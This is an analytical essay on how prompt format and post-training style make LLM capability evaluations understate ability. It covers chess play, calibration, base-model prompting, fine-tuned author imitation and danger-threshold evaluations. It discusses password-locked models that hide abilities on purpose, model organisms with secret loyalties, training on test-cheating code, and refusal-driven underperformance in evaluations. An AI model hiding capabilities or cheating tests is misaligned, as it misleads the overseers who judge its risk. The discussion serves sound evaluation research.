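- Different types of training data compete with one another.

A week later, Dynomight had a partial answer. Willison (2024) reports in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that the two prompt changes that helped GPT-4o the most were including three examples of a game so far and a valid next move, and having the model repeat the entire game before adding its move. With these changes, the chat model played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, but Willison found the prompting results more convincing.

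Repeating the game probably works because it puts a list of moves in GPT-4o's answer, right before the model's own move. This list is much like the PGN that the older model continued.

The prompts didn't change GPT-4o's weights, so the skill they recovered must already have been in the model, and tuning can't have destroyed it entirely. Tuning may still have weakened it. GPT-4o was newer and generally more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, so without any damage it might have played better than that model rather than almost as well.

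Willison quotes a December 2023 OpenAI paper which disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN format, all between players rated 1,800 or higher. That could explain why, in late 2024, no other developer's models had played chess well, but not why GPT-4 played so badly as a chat model, since it had been trained on the games. Differences in architecture or competition between types of data might also explain differences between model families, but neither would make a single model improve when its prompt changed.

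Illegal moves make the gap between the models look larger than the difference in their judgment. In tests by Adam Karvonen, cited in the forum discussion, many of GPT-4's losses to the instruct model came from illegal moves. A model that makes a legal move 98% of the time has only a 45% chance of getting through 40 moves without an illegal one (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45). If an illegal move forfeits the game, such a model will look very weak even if its legal moves are good.

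Outside OpenAI's models, Dynomight found no comparable gap between base and chat versions. Those models may have learned too little chess for post-training to hide. But a commenter in the forum discussion noticed that the base models had been prompted with instructions, which is the wrong format for them. A base model might therefore have played no better than its chat version even if it knew more chess, so the missing gap is weak evidence that post-training left chess skill untouched in those model families.

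Later models' performance still depended on format. *LLM CHESS* (2025) had more than 50 models play by choosing actions in a conversation, and their results varied widely with the format of the conversation and prompt. Play has also improved. In February 2026, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* ranked Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash highest at chess, with a significant gain over the Gemini 2.5 generation.

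Models were still making illegal chess moves in July 2026. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary written by Claude, calls frontier models' results novice-level and reports that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its rate of legal moves from 8% to 73%. The summary concludes that the models fail to keep track of the board. That may be right, but any move copied from the list would have been legal, so the 27% of moves that were still illegal must have another cause, such as ignoring the list or writing moves in the wrong form.

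### GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training

Multiple-choice tests avoid much of the format problem. The evaluator can read off the probability that a model gives to each option letter, whether or not the model would have written a tidy answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of this kind. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, OpenAI grouped the options by the probability GPT-4 gave them and checked how often the options in each group were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

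ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. GPT-4's error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after, about ten times as large.

OpenAI's exam results suggest that post-training did not damage what the model knew, even though it made the calibration worse. On multiple-choice questions from a range of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. Accuracy depends only on which option a model ranks first. Post-training can spoil the calibration by pushing the probabilities further apart without changing that ranking.

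Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had already found that a simple adjustment largely corrects this kind of error. They divided the logarithms of a tuned model's probabilities by a single number, the temperature, and converted the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. If a model gives one option 95% and splits the rest equally among three others, their temperature of 2.5 lowers the 95% to about 63% without changing the order of the options. Using the same temperature for thousands of questions can't add information about which answers are doubtful, so the tuned model must have kept most of that information.

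The correction makes the probabilities less extreme, which shows that the tuned models had been overconfident. A model can evidently add caveats to its prose while assigning overconfident probabilities to the options.

We can learn little from the GPT-4 curves about the confidence that a tuned model states in words or numbers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that several chat models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their underlying probabilities, often with about half the error. Later results have been mixed (Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting models were poorly calibrated), so an evaluator has to check the stated numbers on each task.

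### Prompting a base model in its own format

Free-text answers need a different remedy. For base models, *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduces a prompt with several worked examples, each laid out as "Problem:" and "Solution:", with the reasoning written out and the final answer in a box. The prompt ends with a new problem and the word "Solution:". Base models often finish an answer and then invent another question, so the program stops the model if it starts to write "Problem:".

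The team compared this prompt with the kind of instruction evaluators give tuned models, which tells the model to act as an expert and reason step by step. They tested each style with and without examples. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests and one logical reasoning test.

| Base model | Instruction | Instruction and examples | Light format | Light format and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
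| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.5% | 12.9% | 25.6% | 49.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.5% | 36.0% | 46.4% | 60.5% |

The Llama model's score rose more than sevenfold with no change to its weights. An evaluator who used only the instruction would have concluded that nearly all of Llama's mathematical ability came from post-training.

Strict grading explained little of the gap when Luan and colleagues regraded the answers with an LLM judge, which could credit a correct solution that left out the box. On one test of Chinese school mathematics, the normal grader gave a base model 20.6% with the instruction and 53.5% with the light format and examples. The judge gave it 22.7% and 53.9%, narrowing the 33-point gap by less than 2 points. The wrong format had mostly kept the model from producing right answers, rather than from getting credit for them.

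Better prompts should also make base models a better guide to their tuned versions. The team tested this on six Llama models with Kendall's rank correlation. For n models, of which P pairs appear in the same order in both rankings, it is

τ = 4P / (n(n − 1)) − 1

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. On the Chinese mathematics test, τ rose from 0.467 with the instruction to 0.867 with the new prompt. Six models make 15 pairs, and the number in the same order in both rankings rose from 11 to 14. The average τ over the six tests rose from 0.412 to 0.778.

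Those six models range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, though, so even a crude test should rank many of the pairs correctly. The team also tried 16 checkpoints (saved versions) from its own training runs on small models, which were presumably much closer in ability. The average correlation for these checkpoints rose only from 0.073 to 0.261, and it fell on one test. The prompt clearly improves a base model's performance, but it is much less reliable for choosing between similar models.

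### Teaching only the answer format

An evaluator can train a prompt instead of searching for a good one. Erkan's *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* describes a method from the German company Aleph Alpha that replaces written instructions with ten trainable vectors placed in front of the question. Training adjusts the vectors for about 80 steps on a benchmark's practice questions and leaves the model unchanged. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes about a minute and a half, and the vectors are about 0.0006% of the model's size.

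The vectors are meant to have enough capacity to convey a format but not enough to teach the subject. To check this, the researchers tracked separately during training whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the response and whether the response had the required format. Correctness stayed flat while the share of responses in the right format rose to between 90% and 100%, which took about 40 steps on multiple-choice tasks and about 80 on free-text tasks.

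In Erkan's example, a base model correctly works out that a child has 16 seashells, then repeats the question and produces wrong answers. The model clearly has the ability, but the grading doesn't detect it. When Luan and colleagues checked for this problem, however, lenient grading recovered few extra correct answers. The two results may differ because the starting prompts differed. Giving credit for a right answer anywhere in a response also carries some risk, since a model that produces several numbers has more chances to include the right one.

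Soft prompts also improved the scores of tuned models, so a fair comparison should give them to both versions. Giving them to both reduced the score gap between base and tuned models more than ordinary prompts did, with or without examples. The method needs access to the model's internals and a supply of practice questions with answers in a fixed form. It therefore suits a mathematics benchmark, but is much harder to apply to a research plan or a design, where no single format is correct and the layout is partly a matter of judgment.

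### Giving every model the same training

The Qwen model in the BOSE comparison is an exception. It scored 58.5% with a bare instruction, although base models supposedly can't follow instructions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), reports that some developers, including Qwen's, now put instruction data into pretraining, which likely explains the score. A recent base model may therefore already have had some of the training that evaluators associate with assistants.

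The study measured how much such training matters by comparing 56 base models, some from before November 2023 and some from after. It used MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps. To allow for the newer models' larger training runs, the researchers fitted this equation:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r + error

C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point where scores start to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. That advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

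The researchers then trained every model on the same material before testing it again. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both advantages shrank to 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more from the extra training, and some that had scored at chance level improved by double digits.

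Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the extra training to only half of a matched set of older models. That half then outscored the other by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had outscored older ones. When they trained both halves again, the lead fell to 0.6 points. In the second, they used two tests on which newer models had no clear advantage when the evaluator compared the likelihood of each possible answer. When they rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models did much better than the older ones. Memorized questions would have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably learned how to handle multiple-choice tests.

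An evaluator could apply the same idea to a base model and its tuned version by training both on the task before comparing them. If the gap closes, it probably came from unequal preparation. But training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach some mathematics as well as a way of answering. The adjusted score therefore describes what a model can do after a certain amount of preparation, and an older model that rises from chance to a good score may not have had the skill beforehand. Ten soft-prompt vectors are much less likely to teach the skill, but they can correct only shallower differences.

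### Whether a base model is trying to be right

Even when a prompt is perfectly formatted, a base model's answers can be hard to interpret. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should not treat these answers as attempts to be correct, because pretraining trains the model only to predict the most likely continuation. Better training data doesn't remove the problem, since even good textbooks contain wrong answers. A textbook may follow "Question: ... Answer:" with a common mistake and then explain why it is wrong, so a base model given that prompt may reproduce the mistake.

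A right answer can also be a coincidence. Researchers have identified a mechanism in language models that finds the names in a passage, suppresses any that have occurred twice and outputs the one that is left. Applied to "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are," this rule gives C, which is valid. But it also gives C after "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are," where the conclusion doesn't follow. An evaluator who tested only one of these patterns could mistake the rule for logic if it was the first, or for biased reasoning if it was the second.

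Chan and colleagues conclude that findings about base models' reasoning can't be assumed to hold for tuned models, which developers train to carry out requests correctly. They compare testing a base model's reasoning to testing a tumor classifier on how well it guesses patients' sex. If it guessed badly for older patients, that wouldn't show how a classifier trained to identify sex would perform.

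The argument undermines the claim that a base model's failure shows a limit of language models in general. One Llama model's jump from 6.5% to 49.2% shows how wrong that claim can be. The argument has less force against repeated success on hard problems that a simple pattern could not solve. Worked examples also narrow the difference, because when every earlier solution in a document is right, the most likely next solution is usually right too. Carlini's chess results fit both points. A model that predicted likely moves played at a strong amateur level, and it played worse when the game so far made bad moves likely.

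When a base model succeeds at a task and its tuned version fails, the model learned the ability in pretraining but may have lost it in tuning. To show that the tuned model still has the ability, an evaluator has to get the answer from the tuned model itself, as Dynomight did with GPT-4o.

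## What prompting and fine-tuning recover

If an evaluator suspects that a tuned model can do more than its score shows, they can rewrite the prompt or fine-tune the model. A new prompt doesn't change the weights but selects among behaviors the model already produces readily, as the example games and repeated move lists did for GPT-4o's chess. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new behavior appears by default, without a special prompt.

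Evaluators usually list only a few habits to avoid in a prompt, but a model's trained style may consist of hundreds, many of which they haven't noticed. A model told to avoid clichés may drop the obvious ones but keep its usual rhythm, structure and upbeat endings. Fine-tuning on a different kind of writing can shift all of these habits together, because it trains the model to match every word of the examples.

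Either method can also supply the ability that the evaluator wants to measure. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) limits prompts to "reasonable" ones, which don't themselves provide the capability. To find out whether a model can translate French words, an evaluator may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French-English dictionary. Training data is harder to judge by this standard, since a few thousand examples might bring out a skill, teach it, or do some of both.

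### Imitating fifty authors

The clearest case of a model's trained style lowering its score comes from creative writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 trained writers with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at imitating 50 celebrated authors, among them Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Junot Díaz. Nearly all the writers were students or graduates of leading American MFA programs in creative writing.

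For each author, the writers received 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage. They then wrote their own version of that passage in up to 450 words, with no time limit. Three writers worked on each author, producing 150 human excerpts. The three models received the same prompt and each wrote one excerpt per author, for another 150. The researchers paired each human excerpt with one from a model.

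The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 30 of the authors, all living. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write the passages from these descriptions, leaving out the passages used in the test. Each copy wrote one excerpt, and the researchers compared it with each of the three human versions, for a total of 90 pairs.

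The 28 writers also served as expert judges, though never of their own work, alongside 516 college-educated general readers. The judges didn't know which texts came from a model. For quality, they chose the better written of two excerpts. For stylistic fidelity, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its voice. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question, for 10,920 judgments in total, 1,440 of them by experts.

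### Preferences before and after fine-tuning

The table gives Chakrabarty and colleagues' odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio above 1 favors the AI text. The last column for each condition shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt.

| Readers and question | Prompting, odds ratio | Chose AI | Fine-tuning, odds ratio | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 27% | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 58% |
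| Experts, fidelity | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 29% | 8.16 (4.69–14.2) | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 57% | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) | 70% |
| General readers, fidelity | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) | 51% | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) | 80% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the preferences behind them. They compare the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt with the odds that a reader picks the human one. If p is the share of choices that go to the AI, then

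odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The published shares for the fine-tuned models fit this formula, and the table's shares for prompting come from applying it to the odds ratios. An odds ratio of 0.13 means that experts chose the human excerpt a little less than three times as often as the AI one, although it could be misread as eight times as often.

The reversal among experts is still large on fidelity, and well outside the margin of error. Their preference for the fine-tuned texts on quality may be slight, because the lower end of the interval is 1.16, or 52% of choices.

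*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gives the more widely quoted figures. With prompting alone, experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs for quality and 72.0% for fidelity. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI text in 62.2% of pairs for quality and 81.1% for fidelity. The paper's 131 lay judges preferred the human text in 44.0% of pairs for quality and 52.7% for fidelity with prompting alone. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI text in 68.9% for quality and 80.0% for fidelity.

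This appears to be the same experiment with the results counted differently, not a replication. The number of writers, the number of pairs and the experts' level of agreement all match. The later paper scores each pair by majority vote, which can enlarge a preference. If three experts each independently choose the human text 73% of the time, the majority chooses it in 82% of pairs. The vote made almost no difference on fidelity (71% of individual choices and 72.0% of pairs), where the experts agreed with one another more often about the prompted texts.

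The 90 pairs also contain only 30 different AI excerpts. If the pairs were independent, the 62.2% would have a margin of error of about 10 points, and the repetition probably makes the true margin wider. Results for individual authors are reassuring, since the fine-tuned model won most of the quality judgments for 28 of the 30 authors and most of the fidelity judgments for 29. But these counts pool all the readers, and general readers made 21 of every 24 judgments, so they are weak evidence about the experts.

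### How much of the penalty came from the house register

Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the human ones. Experts were also less likely to choose prompted excerpts with higher Pangram scores. The odds that they would choose an excerpt were about 6 times lower for fidelity and 7 times lower for quality at the highest possible score than at the lowest. Fine-tuning greatly weakened this link. This pattern is consistent with experts marking the models down for their register.

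The researchers could trace only part of the penalty to particular features. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between detection and expert preference, and three measured features together for 25.4%. The remaining three-quarters may reflect other habits of style, or real weaknesses that tend to accompany them, such as thin characters. After fine-tuning, the clichés' share fell to 1.3%, which the team could not distinguish from zero.

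General readers, by contrast, were evenly split on the fidelity of the prompted texts and preferred them on quality. Chakrabarty and Dhillon read both groups' explanations and found that general readers mostly praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, while experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and how particular sentences worked. One general reader complained of "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, although long sentences were a well-known feature of his style.

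Whether the house register lowers a score therefore depends on who grades the writing. An evaluator who hired only general readers would have concluded that the three models already wrote as well as trained writers, and would have had no reason to suspect hidden ability. The general readers also agreed with one another on quality only slightly more than chance (0.08, against 0.41 for the experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Even the experts' judgments are a limited measure of literary quality, since one of the writers admitted in an interview afterward to looking mainly for readability.

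The two halves of the experiment differ in more than the fine-tuning. The prompted texts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned texts all came from GPT-4o and covered 30. Comparing results for the same 30 authors removes the difference in authors. Fine-tuning raised the AI's share of choices for 29 of the 30 on fidelity, with a median gain of 34.2 points, and for 24 on quality, with a median gain of 13.4 points. The change of models could still be a confound, because if GPT-4o was already the best of the three at this task, some of the apparent gain comes from dropping the other two.

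### Did fine-tuning release an ability or teach one?

Fine-tuning on an author's complete works gives a model far more information than prompting does. Chakrabarty and Dhillon calculate that it used 583 times as many tokens on average. Fine-tuning may have removed a habit that hid the models' existing ability, or it may have taught them to imitate an author, such as Margaret Atwood, from her books.

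Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, judge such cases by what the model could practically produce before the training, given a realistic budget of attempts and computing power. Training elicits a capability if it only makes some of those outputs more likely, and creates one if it lets the model produce outputs that it practically couldn't before. The type of training doesn't determine which of these happens. Fine-tuning on examples can create a capability when the examples come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning can merely elicit one.

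A large gain in performance doesn't settle it either. For two possible answers A and B, the formula given earlier for preference tuning implies

log-odds of A over B after training = log-odds before + β × (reward of A − reward of B)

Suppose a model asked for a story writes a distinctive one once in 1,000 attempts and uses its usual style the rest of the time. The log-odds of the distinctive story are about −6.9. With β at 50, a reward advantage of 0.14 adds 50 × 0.14 = 7 to the log-odds, and the model writes the distinctive story about half the time. Its score would rise sharply, although it could already write such a story. Li and Liu show that training on examples can be described the same way, with the examples in place of the reward.

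Their criterion depends heavily on the budget. A language model gives almost every string of words at least a tiny probability, so nearly any output is possible in the strict sense. If a story appears on average once in 1,000 attempts, 100 attempts have only a 10% chance of producing it, while 10,000 are almost certain to. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts could therefore classify a gain as creation, while one who makes 10,000 could classify the same gain as elicitation. Li and Liu accept this and present the idea as a diagnostic with no single way to measure it. Their paper is an argument and reports no experiments.

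Li and Liu expect many changes of format and style to be easy to elicit, because the model already produces the behavior readily and a modest amount of training should stabilize it. Long chains of reasoning or tool use are harder to elicit. A model may be capable of every step and still almost never complete the sequence, because it has to pass through many unlikely intermediate states. More examples of finished answers may not help much, and the evaluator may need a search procedure or feedback on the intermediate steps.

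The published comparison isn't enough to apply the criterion to the fifty authors, because the researchers collected only one excerpt per author from each prompted model. An evaluator would need to draw hundreds from the original GPT-4o with the same prompt and have experts look for any as good as those produced after fine-tuning.

The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning released an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. The amount of text in an author's complete works had almost no relation to how well the fine-tuned model did, which fits the idea that the ability was already there. But even the shortest collection may have been long enough to teach the author's voice. In experts' judgments, fidelity rose more than quality, as expected if training taught that particular author's style. The rise in quality is easier to explain by the loss of the house register, since training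 on any good prose might have had that effect.

A simple control would help separate the two. If a model trained on Atwood's books also wrote better imitations of Díaz, the gain would have to come from dropping old habits or from better writing in general, because the model could hardly have learned Díaz's voice from Atwood. Until someone runs such a test, the experiment is good evidence that a prompted score can understate what a model will do after fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about what it could do beforehand.

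### Tests with an ability hidden on purpose

Researchers can remove this uncertainty by hiding the ability themselves. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. A locked model's score with the password shows how much there is to recover.

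The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the coding task, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model when the password was missing.

Fine-tuning on correct examples worked very well. On tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning clearly elicited an ability the model already had. Brief training on recognition similarly restored steerability in the viewpoint experiments. The error-explaining task was a partial exception. Its scores stayed well below the locked model's best, probably because the model could not closely imitate the reference explanations.

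Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter does and is harder to memorize. A choice among four letters carries at most two bits, so a handful of such answers gives the model little to learn from. An evaluator who sees no improvement after ten multiple-choice examples could easily be wrong to conclude that the model lacks the knowledge.

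Training also recovered skills that the examples didn't cover. Training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others. Even when different subjects had different passwords, training on one subject often unlocked the rest. The method was much less effective when the examples came from a subject that had never been locked.

In the variation most relevant to style, the researchers replaced the password with a difference in format. The model gave good answers when questions and answers followed one layout and poor answers when they followed another. The results were similar to those with a password. A few good examples may therefore correct a habit that ties competence to a certain layout, such as the one that made Tülu 3 answer too briefly.

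The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own hidden level, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude. The problem will grow if models surpass the people or systems that write the examples, because no one could then write examples that show the models' best performance.

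An evaluator who can't write good answers may still be able to recognize them. In one method the team tried, the model answered 640 problems, training reinforced the best 64 answers, and the cycle repeated up to 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining errors, but it did poorly on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce.

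These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. A password is a simple switch, while real habits depend on context in more complicated ways. The team had also given the models extra training on the tasks before locking them, which may have made the good answers unusually easy to recover. To check this, they trained very small models that were locked from the start. Unlocking those took two to four times as many examples, though still not many. The team also did not try to make the locks withstand clever prompts, so the experiments provide little evidence of how much prompting alone would have recovered.

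### Whether modified models are good stand-ins

Researchers call a model with a deliberately introduced flaw a "model organism," by analogy with laboratory mice. A newer objection is that creating the flaw may damage the model in other ways, so that results on it don't carry over to ordinary models. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from 2026, tested several public collections of such models, including models that play a character, have a secret loyalty, or were trained on narrowly harmful data.

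Most of the organisms still did well on MMLU, but none came close to its starting model across the whole set of tests, which also covered following instructions, consistent preferences and predicting ordinary web text. One organism produced its reasoning in the proper form only 56% of the time, down from 100%. In another group, 15.2% of 18,584 responses mentioned the invented AI system or laboratory from the training documents. Of 300 such mentions the team checked, 41% were unrelated to the question.

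Other researchers replied that the evidence is weaker than it looks. One who had worked on the hidden-loyalty models said the team had trained them with a template that omitted reasoning, which probably explains the broken reasoning. Another noted that a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow precise instructions less well, and that the losses on MMLU were small.

Arcadia Alignment did not test password-locked models, which are partly protected from the problem because recovery is measured against the same model's score with the password. General damage from the locking should lower both that score and the recovered one. But the comparison can't show whether the lock resembles a habit left by commercial post-training, so successful unlocking is poor evidence of how often a method will work, even though it is good evidence that the method can.

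### Skills learned in one manner and tested in another

Fine-tuning would be much less useful for eliciting skills if they stayed tied to the style in which the model learned them. A model that learned chemistry from confident answers might then do worse when answering cautiously, and a test in either tone would miss part of its ability.

Researchers looked for this effect in informal experiments in 2026, mainly in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They trained the model on two tasks at once, each in a different style, then asked it to do each task in the other task's style. The pairs of styles were bold and plain type, hedged and confident wording, and step-by-step reasoning and bare answers. The tasks were news questions from 2024, looking up values in two tables, and chess puzzles. The researchers chose these tasks because the model could barely do them, or not at all, before training, so the training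 had to teach a new skill.

On the news questions and the table exercise, the model's skills carried over almost completely between bold and plain type, and between hedged and confident wording. But when the model learned to answer the news questions with written reasoning, its accuracy without reasoning lagged further behind as training went on, even though recalling a fact shouldn't require reasoning. In chess, the hardest task, even a change of typeface or tone substantially reduced performance.

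The chess result deserves some caution because the answers were longer than in the other tasks and the model increasingly failed to follow the instruction to change its style, sometimes entirely. The researchers stopped counting once it complied less than half the time. If the pattern holds up, it is awkward for evaluators, because changing the style would reduce performance most on the difficult open-ended tasks they care about most.

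Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a training technique called inoculation prompting. They trained models on flawed examples, such as code that cheats its tests, with prompts that openly asked for the flaw. In four settings, the models picked up less of the bad behavior and still learned most of the desired skill. The prompts evidently tied the bad behavior to the request for it, while the models could use most of the skill without that request.

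The separation may not always be so clean. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke study seven such setups and argue that any constant feature of the training data, such as a fixed system prompt or a repeated phrase, can become a condition for everything the model learns alongside it. Apparent selective learning may then be a general failure to carry behavior into a new setting. In their experiments, steps that brought back the desired trait in the test setting also brought back more of the unwanted one.

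An evaluator can guard against this by varying the wording and layout of the training examples and by testing in more than one format. Otherwise the fine-tuned score may reflect the format as much as the model's ability. Researchers who fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to play chess got much better results when the prompt listed the moves so far in a single block than when it split them into alternating chat messages. A low score after fine-tuning therefore does not set an upper limit on the model's ability, even when the training went well.

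### When fine-tuning spoils free text

Fine-tuning can also create a new style problem. Multiple-choice questions are attractive training material because a program can check the answers, but training on them teaches a model to reply with a single letter. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when such a model has to write more than a letter.

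The team fine-tuned four chat models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on five datasets. Two of these, ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), required very short answers. Accuracy on both rose quickly. The team then gave the models 1,840 free-text questions about unsafe requests. Some of the models trained on ARC and BoolQ answered with a letter or a single word, as if choosing from options.

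Llama Guard, Meta's model for classifying unsafe text, labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, so one model's apparent rate of harmful responses rose as its answers became less coherent. The training had made the model worse at writing, but someone who saw only the totals would have concluded that it had made the model more dangerous.

The same mistake could distort a capability test in the other direction. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on multiple-choice biology questions to bring out its knowledge, then asks it to plan an experiment. If the model replies "C," a grader will give it no credit, and the evaluator may conclude that it can't plan experiments. Evaluators usually test the version with the highest accuracy on the training task, which would not catch the problem. In the study, that accuracy was generally highest at the end of training, so the version they pick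 may well have lost its ability to write at length.

These models were small, and the damage was most obvious with the two narrowest formats. Larger models may be damaged less. Either way, evaluators can easily take the precaution of training on answers of the kind the test requires and reading a sample of the model's free text before and after. The trainable vectors that Aleph Alpha places in front of a question carry less risk, because the evaluator can remove them before the next test.

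## Deciding whether a model is below a danger threshold

Developers tie their strongest safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Passing a sound test shows that a model has the ability the test measures, whatever style it answers in. Failing is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the evaluator may not have brought it out.

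### The allowance for underelicitation

Let s be the measured score, T the threshold on the same scale, and m the most that better elicitation and fairer grading could plausibly add. The score is good evidence that the model is below the threshold only if

s + m < T

Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model solves 45% of 200 tasks. The 15-point gap may be less safe than it looks, because the evaluator knows of several reasons why the score could be too low.

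| Source of the allowance | Points |
|---|---|
| The model refused 3% of the tasks and might have solved them all | 3 |
| Experts reread the failed answers and found that 2% of all tasks had correct answers without credit | 2 |
| An earlier model gained 5 points from fine-tuning on similar tasks | 5 |
| Margin of error on 200 tasks | 7 |

The allowance comes to 17 points and the total to 62%, so the evaluator can't rule out that the model is above the threshold. With 800 tasks, the margin of error would shrink to about 3.4 points. If nothing else changed, the total would be 58.4%, just under the threshold.

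Adding up the worst cases is deliberately cautious, because some of them overlap. For example, fine-tuning may have helped the earlier model partly by stopping its refusals. The fine-tuning figure is the least certain of the four, since it comes from a different model. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model under test should do so and use the new score as s.

A score above the threshold is conclusive only if the test is valid. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of planning and running covert influence campaigns. Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of danger, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Anthropic also has doubts about a test of whether models can get past DNA suppliers' screening, because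 the automatic grader can pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that might.

The inequality matters in at least one real case. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, it treated a score above 0.80 on either of two long virology tasks as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one and 0.77 on the other, where two earlier Claude models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that the rubric explicitly rewards, rather than to a real loss of ability. Adding just 0.05 to correct for this would raise the score to 0.82, matching the better of the earlier models, so the 0.77 is poor evidence that Mythos 5 was below the threshold. The low score had little practical effect, because Anthropic was already applying the relevant safeguards for other reasons.

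### Helpful-only models

Evaluators gave the virology tasks to a helpful-only version of Mythos 5, which lacks the usual training to refuse. They therefore didn't have to guess how many refused questions the model would have got right. But removing refusals can leave other habits in place, and Mythos 5 still lost points on the virology tasks because of its habit of brevity.

Mythos 5.1 shows why developers need these versions. It has the same weights as Fable 5.1, the version for general use, but looser safeguards on dangerous topics. Looser safeguards don't remove the refusals the model learned in post-training. Anthropic found that three kinds of biological and chemical testing were "prone to refusal-based underperformance": red-teaming, in which people probe the model for dangerous uses; trials of how much the model helps people; and automated tests about known weapons. It took several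 of the scores from a helpful-only version saved earlier in training. It ran its automated tests about novel weapons on the final model.

The snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks in dual-use or harmful biology. Anthropic does not think this affected its conclusions much. If the model refused 2% of tasks, refusals could lower its score by at most 2 points, but the effect of partial underperformance is harder to bound because the grader sees only a weaker answer.

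A more serious concern is that the helpful-only snapshot may have been worse at science than the model it stood in for. Red-teamers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, figures for yields and doses that turned out to be guesses, and exaggerated claims about what a design could achieve. Anthropic saw similar faults in the ordinary Mythos 5.1 but suspects they were somewhat more pronounced in the helpful-only version. It says this modestly reduces its confidence in the assessment.

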